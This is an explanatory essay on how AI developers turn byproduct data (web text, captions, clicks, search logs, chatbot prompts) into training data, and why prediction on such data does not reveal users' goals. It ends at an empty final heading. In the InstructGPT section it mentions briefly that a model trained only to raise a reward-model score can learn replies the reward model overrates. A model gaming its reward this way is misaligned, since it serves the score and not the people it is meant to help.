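# Training AI on data people leave behind, and what that data can show about their goals

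## What is byproduct data, and how can a model learn from it?

Byproduct data is information that people generate while doing something else, and that a developer later reuses to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A model here is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Training means running examples through the model and adjusting the settings so that its outputs fit the examples better. Paying people to write those examples is slow and expensive, but the web, the servers of shops and search engines, and the logs of office software already hold enormous quantities of text, pictures and recorded behaviour.

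There are two kinds of byproduct data. Repurposed content is material that people made deliberately, but not as training data, such as a recipe blog, a holiday photo with a caption or a program on a code-sharing site. A behavioural trace is a record of what someone did, such as a click, a purchase, a phone's location or a keystroke. A blogger knowingly publishes a post for others to read, whereas someone who hovers over a link for two seconds probably doesn't know that a server recorded it.

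Suppose a person types "how to fix a dripping tap" into a search engine, opens three of the results, watches half of a video and then posts a question on a home-repair forum. The question becomes repurposed content when a developer copies it into a training set, as do the three pages and the video, which other people made for their own reasons. The page visits and viewing time are behavioural traces. The search query is harder to classify because its words, which the person chose, are content, but the rest of the log entry (the time, the results shown and which one the person opened) is a trace.

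### Data exhaust

Part of this material has an older and better-known name, "data exhaust". Word Spy's *data exhaust*, an entry in an online dictionary of new words, traces the phrase to the Wall Street Journal of 7 December 1998. Steve Markowitz, chief executive of a company called Intellipost, told the paper that every click on a page throws off data, and that the question was how to harness it meaningfully. Fifteen years later the book *Big Data*, as quoted in Mayfield's blog post *Another useful insight from Big Data* (2013), defined data exhaust as data that people shed as a byproduct of their actions and movements. Online, that means where they click, how long they look at a page, where the cursor hovers and what they type.

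Everything on that list except the typing is a trace. The usual definition of "data exhaust" leaves out essays, photographs and forum answers because their authors meant to create them. The term is too narrow for this subject, since AI developers use both traces and deliberate work, and a chatbot's training depends far more on essays than on cursor movements.

People reused byproduct data long before the term existed. *Data, data everywhere* (Cukier, 2010), a special report for The Economist, describes how Matthew Fontaine Maury of the American navy pooled the logbooks of ships crossing the Pacific in the mid-1800s to find the routes with the best winds and currents. Captains had kept those logs to run their own ships. Maury gave a copy of his maps to any captain who handed over a logbook, so the contributors at least knew about the reuse and got something back.

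Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, thinks this sort of exchange has disappeared, and she dislikes the exhaust metaphor because it helps hide the loss. In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) argues that people are less likely to contest the extraction of data once technologists have relabelled it as waste. Her list of what companies capture includes both content, such as emails, photos, songs and videos, and traces, such as locations, purchases, page views and misspelled words.

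Zuboff calls the business built on all this "surveillance capitalism". In an interview, Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), she says companies claim private experience as free raw material and translate it into behavioural data. They use the data to compute "prediction products", which are estimates of what people will do now, soon and later, and sell these to other businesses. On her account, Google did this first, by collecting more behavioural data than its services needed and using the surplus to make predictions for advertisers. A passage from her book, quoted in *The goal is to automate us* (2019), distinguishes this "behavioural surplus" from the data used to improve the service itself. She has since extended the argument to generative AI, which produces text and images. HuffPost's *Shoshana Zuboff, profesora emérita de Harvard* summarises a newspaper column in which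 she treats the collection of texts, images, videos, voices and faces for training as a second phase of the same appropriation.

Most of this is an argument about power and consent, which her 2015 article bases largely on two papers by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian. It is weak evidence about what a model can learn, but one of her claims is relevant. She calls Google "formally indifferent" to what its users say or do, as long as the company can capture it and convert it into data. The firm, in her account, has no interest in what an action meant to the person. Cukier's account of the same company seems almost to contradict hers. He writes that a search may return two million pages, and that users "tell" Google what they are looking for by choosing one of them.

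The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Zuboff grants that advertisers value the data most as a signal of people's inner lives, so the firm cares about meaning wherever it helps prediction. Cukier's click identifies a page that suited a query, but nothing in his description of the system requires anyone to find out why the person wanted that page.

### From a record to a training example

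To train a model on byproduct data such as a log file, the developer has to turn each record into an exercise with either a right answer or a score, so that the training procedure can evaluate the model's output. Developers have four main ways of doing this.

The simplest method is to hide part of the record and have the model predict it. Suppose the forum post contains the sentence "I replaced the washer but the tap still drips". The model receives everything up to and including "still" and assigns a probability to each word that might follow, such as 30% to "leaks", 20% to "drips" and almost 0% to "sings". The writer's actual word was "drips", so the procedure adjusts the model's settings to make "drips" slightly more probable after those words, then moves on to the next hidden word. No one has to grade the predictions, because the text contains the answers. Over an enormous number of sentences,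 the model learns spelling and grammar. It also learns a fair amount about plumbing, because learning the link between worn washers and drips improves its predictions.

This is how developers pretrain language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making these models, and developers gather posts like this one into very large web-text datasets for it. The method also works outside language. A developer can blank out a patch of a photograph and train a model to fill it in, or hide the third page in the tap-owner's browsing history and train a model to predict it from the first two.

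Another way is to find two things that already belong together and treat one as the label for the other. The standard case is a photo and its caption. Someone wrote "our new kitchen tap" under a picture so that friends would know what they were looking at, and the developer gets a labelled image for free. The tap owner's evening produced several such pairs: the video and its title, the query and the page the person opened, and the forum question and the reply a stranger later wrote.

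Cukier describes two early products that Google built from pairs. For translation, Google had European Commission documents in around 20 languages and thousands of scanned books that existed in more than one language. Its system used statistics to work out which phrase in one language most often corresponded to which phrase in another. IBM tried the same thing in the early 1990s with the English and French records of Canada's Parliament, but abandoned the project. Franz Och, a Google engineer, said IBM failed because it had only a few million documents, while Google had billions. The spell-checker relied on traces instead. People typed a misspelling into the search box and then clicked on the right result, and each click linked a wrong spelling to a correct one. Google got this data for free, whereas Microsoft says it spent several million dollars over 20 years on a spell-checker for its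 word processor.

The quality of a training pair depends on how accurately the developer has guessed the relationship between its two parts. Clicking on a corrected spelling is almost the same as confirming it. Opening a page after a search is weaker evidence that the page answers the query, because the person has not read it yet.

Developers can also train a model to copy what a person did in a recorded situation, which researchers call behavioural cloning. In the tap case, the situation is a screen showing ten search results and the action is a click on one of them. With many such examples, a developer could train an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to look something up in a browser. The mathematics is nearly the same as for predicting a hidden word, but the agent then performs the click it predicts. It also learns people's mistakes, so if the tap's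 owner opened two useless pages before a decent one, an agent that copies faithfully will do the same unless the developer filters those clicks out.

The last way is to treat someone's reaction as a reward. The system produces an output, a person reacts, and a rule chosen by the developer converts the reaction into a number, which is the reward. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Cukier's example from search is similar but simpler: if most people who search for a term go to the eighth result, the algorithm moves that result up. A video service could score its recommendation to the tap-owner by the share of the video they watched, which here is 0.5. Unlike copying, reward training isn't limited to what people in the logs already did. The system can try outputs that nobody has produced before and keep whatever scores well, so the result depends heavily on whether the score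 measures the right thing.

Copying and reward matter most in post-training, which makes a pretrained model follow instructions and behave as its developer intends. A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may well follow the tap-owner's question with a second question in the same style, as forum pages often do. Post-training typically gives the model good replies to imitate, then rewards it for replies that score well. Developers pay people to write many of the examples and rate many of the replies. This paid work is not byproduct data, because the people who produced it knew what it was for. But a reply that a developer takes from a repair forum is byproduct data, and so is a score computed from whether a chatbot's user continued the conversation.

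A click can be explicit feedback or byproduct data, depending on what the user is trying to do. Linguee, a German translation start-up in Cukier's report, showed people snippets of possible translations and asked them to click on the best. Those clicks are explicit feedback because the users were judging quality. A click on a search result looks the same in a server log, but the searcher is only trying to get to a page.

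One practical advantage of traces over content is that people keep producing them. Cukier notes that Google's translation system, although built on a large amount of text, lacked the "recursive" quality of search and spell-check, where each use of the product yields data for improving it. In his example, a search gives the user a dollar's worth of value, the user's clicks give back a cent's worth, and the next user gets $1.01 worth. But this loop also limits the data, because the tap-owner could only click on pages that the search engine had listed.

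### What the tap records leave open

Every record from that evening could be used to train a model, but none of them shows whether the tap still drips. The person may have found the answer halfway through the video, closed it, changed the washer and posted on the forum to check that a little remaining moisture was normal. They may equally have stopped watching because the video showed a different sort of tap, posted in frustration and called a plumber in the morning. Either way, they leave a query, three page visits, half a video and a post. The wording of the post might suggest which happened, if the person explained themselves, but the viewing log would be the same.

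A goal is the outcome a person is trying to bring about in a task. Here the goal might be to have a working tap, to learn enough plumbing not to need help next time, or just to stop the noise and get some sleep. In the last case, a cloth under the spout would do until the weekend. Someone helping in person would act differently depending on the goal, for example by teaching the repair or finding a cloth.

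Preferences are a separate matter, because they concern how a person ranks outcomes, and that ranking can change from hour to hour. At eleven at night, the tap's owner may prefer watching another repair video to crawling under the sink. Clicks and viewing time closely track this momentary preference. Asked the next day, with time to think, the same person might say they would rather have turned off the water and gone to bed. The evening's logs don't record this considered preference, because the person formed it only afterwards.

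A developer who cannot measure the goal or the considered preference has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Minutes watched can be a proxy for help received. The end of a search can be one too, because people often stop looking once they have found what they need. But people also stop looking when they give up, and a system trained on this proxy will count both as successes. Kleinberg and others call the task of inferring mental states from behaviour the inversion problem.

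For many products the gap is harmless. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, told Cukier that "understanding" turns out to be overrated and that statistical analysis can do much without it. A spell-checker, for example, can correct "driping" without knowing whether the person typing is a plumber, a tenant or a novelist, because the right spelling is the same for all of them. But an assistant giving advice about a dripping tap needs to know whether the person wants a lesson on washers or a plumber's phone number, and their clicks and viewing time that evening are consistent with either.

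## How did text and images made for other purposes become training data?

Canadian law requires Parliament to keep its proceedings in both English and French. Members can speak either language, and after each sitting translators complete the record, called Hansard, in both. This record gave researchers at IBM several million already translated sentences.

### Translation from parliamentary records

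Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, wanted a computer to learn translation from statistics. To translate a French sentence F, their program looks for the English sentence E with the largest value of

Pr(E) × Pr(F | E).

The first factor is the probability of E as a piece of English, which favours sentences whose words come in a normal order. The program can estimate it from English text alone. The other factor is the probability that a translator who was given E would write F, and to estimate that, the program needs pairs of sentences that translate each other. (Bayes' theorem also divides the product by Pr(F), but F is the same for every candidate, so the division doesn't affect which one wins.)

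The English and French versions of the Canadian Hansard do not match sentence for sentence, because translators sometimes merge or split sentences and occasionally leave one out. Brown, Lai and Mercer (1991), in *Aligning Sentences in Parallel Corpora*, used notes in the record, such as speakers' names and the time of day, as fixed points for matching the two versions. Between those points, their program compared only the number of words per sentence, not their meaning, since a long English sentence usually has a long French translation. They discarded the roughly 10% of the text where the fixed points didn't match. After ten days on a mainframe, they had nearly 2.9 million one-to-one pairs. They and their colleagues checked 1,000 of these by hand and found only six that were not translations.

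Translators had already been paid to produce these labels, but the sentence pairs didn't show which French word went with which English one. In one experiment, the IBM group first treated each of 9,000 common French words as an equally likely translation of each of 9,000 English words. The program used those guesses to estimate which words in 40,000 sentence pairs belonged together, used the estimates to improve the guesses, and repeated both steps. It ended with "le" as the most likely translation of "the" (61%), followed by "la" (18%).

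The model gave "bravo" a 99% probability as the French translation of "hear", because English-speaking members show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" and French speakers shout "Bravo!". That translation works in a debating chamber but is wrong almost everywhere else. In a second experiment, which limited the English vocabulary to 1,000 words, Brown and colleagues translated 73 new French sentences and judged 48% of the results reasonable. Correcting the output still took about 60% fewer keystrokes than typing the translations from scratch.

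According to ISI's *Aligned Hansards of the 36th Parliament of Canada*, a later public release of 1.3 million pairs, the copyright statement on Parliament's website allows people to use and reproduce its content. Another drawback of translated text is that people don't write translations quite as they write originals. Church, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging trends*, call the result "translationese" and find too much of it in multilingual resources, including Wikipedia. They regard it as noise that makes results on translated tests a poor guide to real tasks.

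### Tasks that people already record

Translation is harder than sorting documents by topic, yet it was one of the first language tasks in which statistical learning did well. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) attribute this to the examples people produce in their ordinary work. News agencies and the European Union translate because they need translations, and broadcasters caption speech because some viewers need captions. Both activities leave behind many inputs paired with correct outputs. People have no everyday reason to label the parts of speech in a sentence, so a developer who wants examples has to hire skilled annotators, who often disagree.

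"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", a paper by three researchers then at Google, advised developers to use the data that exists at scale rather than hope for annotated data that doesn't. In 2006, Google had released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of unfiltered web text, spelling mistakes included, and the researchers thought the collection's size outweighed its faults. One of their examples was a method for filling a hole in a photograph with pixels from other photographs, which gave poor results with thousands of photos to draw on and good ones with millions.

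Their argument implies that collecting more web pages won't help much with tasks that people perform without recording them. A good shop assistant, for example, works out what a customer is after before recommending anything, and does so dozens of times a day. The till records the sale, but usually nobody writes down the customer's situation, the assistant's guess about it, or whether that guess was right.

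A decade later, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that the web contained more tasks than this argument might suggest. They noticed that ordinary pages often demonstrate a task in passing, as when a reporter quotes a politician in French and then gives the English. They suspected that a large enough language model would learn such tasks simply from predicting the text. Their model, GPT-2, matched or beat three of four baseline systems on a reading test without using the test's 127,000 or more training examples. So nobody needs to have compiled a collection of examples, as long as someone has written the task down, even by accident.

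### Choosing pages by votes and pictures by captions

The GPT-2 team wanted text on as many subjects as possible. The obvious source was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages dating back to 2008, but they found much of it unintelligible, and paying people to sort it would have cost too much. They turned to Reddit, a discussion site where users post links and vote on them, and collected every outbound link from posts that scored at least three. They called the score a rough sign that other users had found the link interesting, educational or just funny.

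This gave Radford and colleagues 45 million links, from which they kept about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, as a dataset named WebText. Reddit users had voted on the links for one another, unaware that they were also choosing text for a language model. Their tastes decided what went in, so a funny page with false claims could get three points, while a dull but accurate manual might never appear on Reddit. The team removed Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it, and the cleaning also removed pages in languages other than English, according to *WebText Background*, the notes of OpenWebText2, a project that rebuilt the dataset.

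Those votes went on to affect pages that no Reddit user had ever linked to. For GPT-3, the next model in the series, OpenAI did use Common Crawl. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how the team trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered web pages. The classifier gave each page a score, and the team kept the page if

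random number > 1 − score.

The random numbers were usually small but occasionally large, so a page that resembled the approved collections had a good chance of getting in, and an unusual page got in now and then. Few people voting on Reddit in 2015 can have expected their votes to help decide which strangers' pages would be used to train a future AI system.

In 2021, most vision systems learned a fixed list of categories from images that paid workers had labelled, so each new category required more labelling. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, wanted to use the text that people had already put next to their pictures. An existing collection of 100 million photos was less useful than its size suggested, because many "titles" were camera-generated filenames and some "descriptions" listed exposure settings. Only 15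 million photos had a title or description in English sentences or phrases.

The team, also at OpenAI, built its own collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the public internet. To cover many subjects, it searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. Most of the queries came from English Wikipedia, including every word that occurred there at least 100 times, so the range of subjects depended largely on what Wikipedia's editors write about.

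CLIP's developers first trained a model to predict the exact words of a caption, which went slowly because people write all sorts of things beside a picture. They then trained their final model, CLIP, on the easier task of matching images to their texts in batches of 32,768 pairs. CLIP turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a true pair more similar and the lists for all other combinations less similar. Each batch has more than a billion possible combinations, because every text also serves as a wrong answer for the other 32,767 images. CLIP matched the accuracy of a well-known earlier system on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that system was trained on.

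The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this sort of supervision as weak and noisy. Captions also have a more systematic gap, because people write them for readers who can see the picture. Someone who posts a photo of a new kitchen tap will probably mention the tap but has little reason to mention the tiles behind it.

OpenAI never released its image collection, so other groups built substitutes. The best known is LAION, whose larger version holds 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. As *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out, LAION imitates the original but uses CLIP as a filter, so CLIP's scoring of how well captions match images helps determine what later models are trained on. The filter could not detect why a picture was online. Scientific American's *Your Personal Information Is Probably Being Used to Train Generative AI Models* reports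 that an artist found a private medical photograph of herself in the dataset.

### How a web crawl becomes a dataset

Common Crawl has since become the usual raw material for language models. It publishes its archive in snapshots, roughly one a month, and most of a snapshot is useless for training. *FineWeb*, a large open dataset from 2024, shows what the cleaning involves. The steps below follow *GneissWeb* (2025), a dataset that builds on it, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024):

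1. Extract the readable text from the code of each page.
2. Drop pages whose address is on a blocklist of adult sites.
3. Run a program that estimates the language, and keep pages that score at least 0.65 for English.
4. Remove pages that repeat themselves or break simple quality rules.
5. Remove near-duplicates within the snapshot. A method called MinHash reduces each page to a short fingerprint, and pages with very similar fingerprints count as copies.
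6. Apply further rules of thumb, some from an older dataset called C4 and some that the team wrote itself.

The team applied this to 96 snapshots and got 15 trillion tokens. Tokens are the units of text that language models process, and each averages about 0.8 of an English word.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) argues that well-filtered web pages alone can train better models than the hand-picked collections that many developers preferred. Its pipeline discarded about half of all documents for not being in English, then 24% of the remainder for poor quality and a further 12% as duplicates. The largest cut was therefore by language rather than quality. Language was also the largest cut in *FineWeb*, where only about 40% of documents passed the English test. *FineWeb2* (2025) used the other 60% and adapted the filters to other languages.

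Filtering cannot add material from people who never posted online. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Scientific American that unequal internet access skews online content towards wealthy and Western people and certain age groups, and that harassment drives some others away.

AI models now do some of the selecting too. To make a smaller version of FineWeb called *FineWeb-Edu*, the developers had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rate pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings. Keeping only pages that scored three or more left 1.3 trillion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* compared models trained on 350 billion tokens each, and the model trained on this version beat those trained on every other open dataset on a combined set of tests. That is good evidence for the filter if the aim is a high score on those tests. But the filter would probably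 rank an angry forum post about a dripping tap below a school lesson on water pressure, even though the post reveals quite a lot about what its author wants.

### Is public text running out?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when developers will have used all the public text that people have written. Their 2024 revision starts from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is somewhat over 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they give a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to use, but that training on the same text several times can effectively multiply the supply by up to five. This leaves the equivalent of about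 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Four more years at that rate would bring them to about 330 trillion, so demand would match the supply of text in about 2028. The full forecast range is 2026 to 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than is efficient for their size.

The stock estimate is very uncertain, with an upper end 16 times its lower end. But at 2.4-fold growth a year, developers would reach the upper end only about three years after the lower end. The assumed growth rate is more doubtful. Villalobos and colleagues say the historical rate can't continue indefinitely, and they expect that synthetic data (text that models generate for training) and more efficient learning might allow further progress.

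Some people in the industry say human data has already run out. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's 2025 claim that AI training had exhausted all human data, and the phrase "peak data" from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. It gives no calculation for either remark, and Musk's date is earlier than the forecast's range.

More website owners are barring AI crawlers. Many sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated crawlers that may visit and the pages they may copy. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used archived web pages to track these files and sites' terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. They covered 14,000 web domains that were sources for three large datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In mid-2023, sites that completely barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler supplied about 1% of the tokens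 in these datasets. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

These numbers overstate how much data any one company lost access to, because a site counted as restricted if it barred even one of the organisations. On the main sites in C4, the rules barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of tokens but Meta's from only 4.1%. Compliance is also voluntary, because robots.txt has no legal force. Terms of service may have some legal force, but most crawlers ignore them. By then, they restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

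News sites, forums and social media account for most of the new restrictions. On the leading news sites, the share of tokens under a full ban rose from 3% to nearly 45% in about a year. A crawler that obeys the rules will therefore collect less text from people arguing and asking for help, and relatively more from shops and organisations describing themselves. Longpre and colleagues projected that full bans would cover another 2% to 4% of all tokens by April 2025, and another 7% to 11% on the leading sites. OpenMined, writing after that date, says publishers are still blocking AI crawlers, sometimes so broadly that they also shut out archives and researchers.

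A new ban on scraping doesn't remove old copies. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI told Scientific American that text scraped from a public site in 2018 will be available forever. Developers who respect the ban mainly lose access to newer material.

Another problem with newer text is that AI systems wrote some of it. Villalobos and colleagues noted that such text was becoming more common and left it out when they estimated how much internet users write. The cleaning steps above can't reliably remove it. Checks for English, repetition and duplicates don't identify who wrote a page, and a fluent chatbot article would probably pass a quality classifier. C4 came from an April 2019 snapshot, more than three years before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have contaminated it. That makes old crawls attractive, but they contain nothing about recent events. AI-written text also provides less evidence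 about people, because a person who writes up a tap repair had some reason to do it, whereas a page that a website generated to attract visitors may reflect nobody's experience of taps.

### Private logs and recordings

OpenMined disputes that there is a data shortage, arguing that nearly all data is private. It estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01% of the world's data and that the rest exceeds 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). OpenMined is a non-profit that builds networks for access to private data, so it has an interest in making this argument.

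OpenMined's percentage isn't much use as a measure of what models could learn. By the page counts that Villalobos and colleagues use, all the plain text on the indexed web takes up less than two million gigabytes, about a hundred-millionth of 180 zettabytes. A model trained on the text of every page in Google's index would therefore have used almost none of the data OpenMined counts. Villalobos and colleagues also mention an older estimate of the world's data, 33 zettabytes a year, which includes replicated data and doesn't separate text from video, so a count like that can grow enormously without adding anything a language model could use.

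OpenMined's stronger argument is about what private records contain. Hospitals hold clinical notes and test results that never appear on the web, and companies hold their staff's working documents. Some of the examples don't involve training, though. When a company connects its Slack messages to ChatGPT, the system can search them when answering a question, but this doesn't by itself add them to a training set.

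Private data has nonetheless been used in training for a long time. Soon after deep neural networks (the family of models that includes today's chatbots) took over speech recognition, a Google team trained its recogniser on speech that users had already sent to the product. Nobody had transcribed these recordings, whereas Hansard came with human translations. *A big data approach to acoustic model training corpus selection* describes how the team ran the recordings through a recogniser that was more accurate but too slow for everyday use, and treated its transcripts as the labels. The team then selected recordings partly by how confident the system was. This method saved a lot of manual transcription, but it probably favoured speakers whom the recogniser already understood.

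Scientific American reports that by 2023 OpenAI was adjusting its models with people's chatbot conversations, Meta was training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Amazon was using some recordings from its Alexa voice assistant. The volume of such data has grown a great deal since. OpenMined estimates that by mid-2025 ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users and received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. It also argues that OpenAI and Perplexity, a search company, launched their own web browsers partly to gain access to people's searches, site visits, clicks and shopping decisions.

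Records like these, along with recordings of office work, could fill some of the gap left by Halevy and colleagues' argument. Someone who spends an hour comparing kitchen taps and buys none is unlikely to write a web page about it. Their browser could log every page they opened, but not the phone call in which their landlord offered to pay.

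## Why does predicting web text not teach a model its user's goal?

The hidden-word exercise of pretraining comes down to one formula. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the tokens of a document, and p for the model's probabilities. Training adjusts the model's settings to make this total, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each term in the loss depends on the probability the model gave the actual next token, based on everything before it. For example, if each word in "The tap still drips" is one token, the model might give "The" a probability of 0.3, "tap" 0.1, "still" 0.05 and "drips" 0.2. With natural logarithms, the four terms are 1.2, 2.3, 3.0 and 1.6, so the loss is about 8.1. If training raises the probability of "drips" to 0.4, the loss falls to about 7.4. The formula doesn't measure whether the tap ever stopped dripping or whether the sentence helped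 anyone who read it.

### Likely continuations of a question

This is why a freshly pretrained model may follow the tap-owner's question with another question. OpenAI's usual example is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Teaching slides from Linköping University reproduce the example.

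This is a reasonable guess about a document. A question could come from several kinds of page, and the probability of any continuation is a weighted average over them:

p(next | prompt) = Σ p(kind | prompt) × p(next | prompt, kind)

Suppose that "How do I fix a dripping tap?" comes from a list of common questions 50% of the time, a forum post 30% of the time, and a page that answers it directly 20% of the time. The list continues with another question, and the forum post probably continues with a detail such as "I've already changed the washer". A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will answer straight away only about 20% of the time, even if its training data included hundreds of good repair guides.

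*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives more examples of GPT-3's replies. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests. Asked what a list in some computer code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote a mock-spiritual dialogue about the flavour of smelly feet. It did answer a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, but claimed that pumpkins are strong magnets. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations, and GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so the examples don't show how often it failed overall.

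People who used GPT-3 learned to work around this. One of the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues wrote to resemble real ones begins with a parent whose second-grader has asked what a passage means. The passage follows, then the parent introduces a version in plain words, and the prompt ends with a colon. The most likely continuation is a simple summary, which is what the user wanted, but the user had to work out what sort of document would contain one.

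### InstructGPT

The OpenAI team described the problem as a mismatch of objectives. Predicting the next token on a web page, they wrote, is different from following the user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Their solution was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they trained further with the help of about 40 contractors, in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good replies to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to produce replies like them.
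2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model-written replies to each prompt. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a score.
3. The main model wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and at this stage no person judged the individual replies.

In the first stage, a model can learn from the contractors' replies by predicting the next token, as it did with web pages, because in this text a helpful answer always follows the request. So pretraining fails to teach the user's goal largely because of what web text contains, and less because of prediction itself.

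The ranking stage does add something that prediction lacks, because it compares replies by quality. For a prompt x, with a reply y₁ that the contractor preferred to another reply y₂, the reward model r has the loss

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a contractor would prefer y₁. A lead of two points means about 88%. Training therefore raises the preferred reply's score relative to the other's wherever the reward model scored them about equally or in the wrong order. During the final stage, the team also penalised the model for drifting too far from its first-stage behaviour, because a model trained only to raise its score can learn to produce replies that the reward model scores too highly.

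The contractors preferred replies from the largest InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable settings), to those from the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when the team gave GPT-3 some examples to get it to follow instructions. The contractors even preferred replies from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

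A separate group who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors, which suggests that the contractors didn't simply like a model they had trained to suit themselves. Customers had written the prompts for an earlier version of InstructGPT, which may have favoured it, but the results hardly changed on prompts written for GPT-3.

This training took far less compute than pretraining. The demonstration stage for the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that so little training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it can do little to teach new ones.

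### Where the prompts came from

Many of InstructGPT's prompts were byproduct data. They came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try out its models, and customers typed them to get an advert written or an article summarised. A recurring notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The training prompts divide up as follows:

| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers |
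|---|---|---|
| Written replies | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Contractors had to write most of the early prompts because customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. Once a model could follow instructions, people started typing them, and OpenAI could collect them.

These logs were valuable because they recorded what people ask for. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Academic collections favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds of task made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

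The logs didn't record what each customer was trying to achieve. Contractors saw each prompt without its context, inferred the customer's intention as best they could, and skipped prompts that were too unclear. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that a customer may have meant something different from what the contractor assumed. InstructGPT therefore learned to satisfy the contractors' guesses about what customers wanted. Those guesses aren't the same as the customers' goals, but satisfying them is a big improvement on continuing a list of questions.

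### What writing reveals about the writer

There is a good argument that prediction teaches a model more about goals than the GPT-3 examples suggest. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that people write in order to achieve things. A writer has beliefs and desires, which lead to an intention to communicate something, which leads to the text. Summing over everything that the writer might have believed, wanted and intended gives

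p(text) = Σ p(beliefs, desires) × p(intention | beliefs, desires) × p(text | intention).

The training data contains only the text. But if the start of a document reveals something about its writer, a model that detects it will predict the rest better. Someone who has just claimed that rutabagas are sentient will probably make other odd claims about vegetables, and a model needs some representation of that person's views to predict which ones.

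Andreas tested this on 10,000 short, invented encyclopedia articles by three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, even where they contradicted each other. No article named its author's type. After he trained a small language model on the articles, he could read the type from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the model's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time. The model had therefore inferred a hidden fact about the writer, and this affected what it wrote.

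Andreas cites similar results for real text, which is messier. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the model tracked whether the reviewer was positive or negative, and predicted this with 92% accuracy in their tests. Setting the unit to an extreme value made the model write glowing or hostile reviews.

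His evidence about goals comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a language model gave truthful answers about 38% of the time. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who wanted to be truthful, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of these prompts included facts about the test questions. The model could evidently give some correct answers that it didn't give by default, because most writers online wouldn't have given them.

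This experiment is weaker evidence that models can infer goals than that they can act on them, because the prompt stated Professor Smith's goal outright. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial representations of beliefs, desires and intentions, and says the experiments cover narrow slices of these, all in English. He also notes that models often settle on the wrong hidden causes when those causes aren't labeled. He suggests that even a few documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help, but ordinary web pages don't have such annotations.

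### Whose goal does the model pursue?

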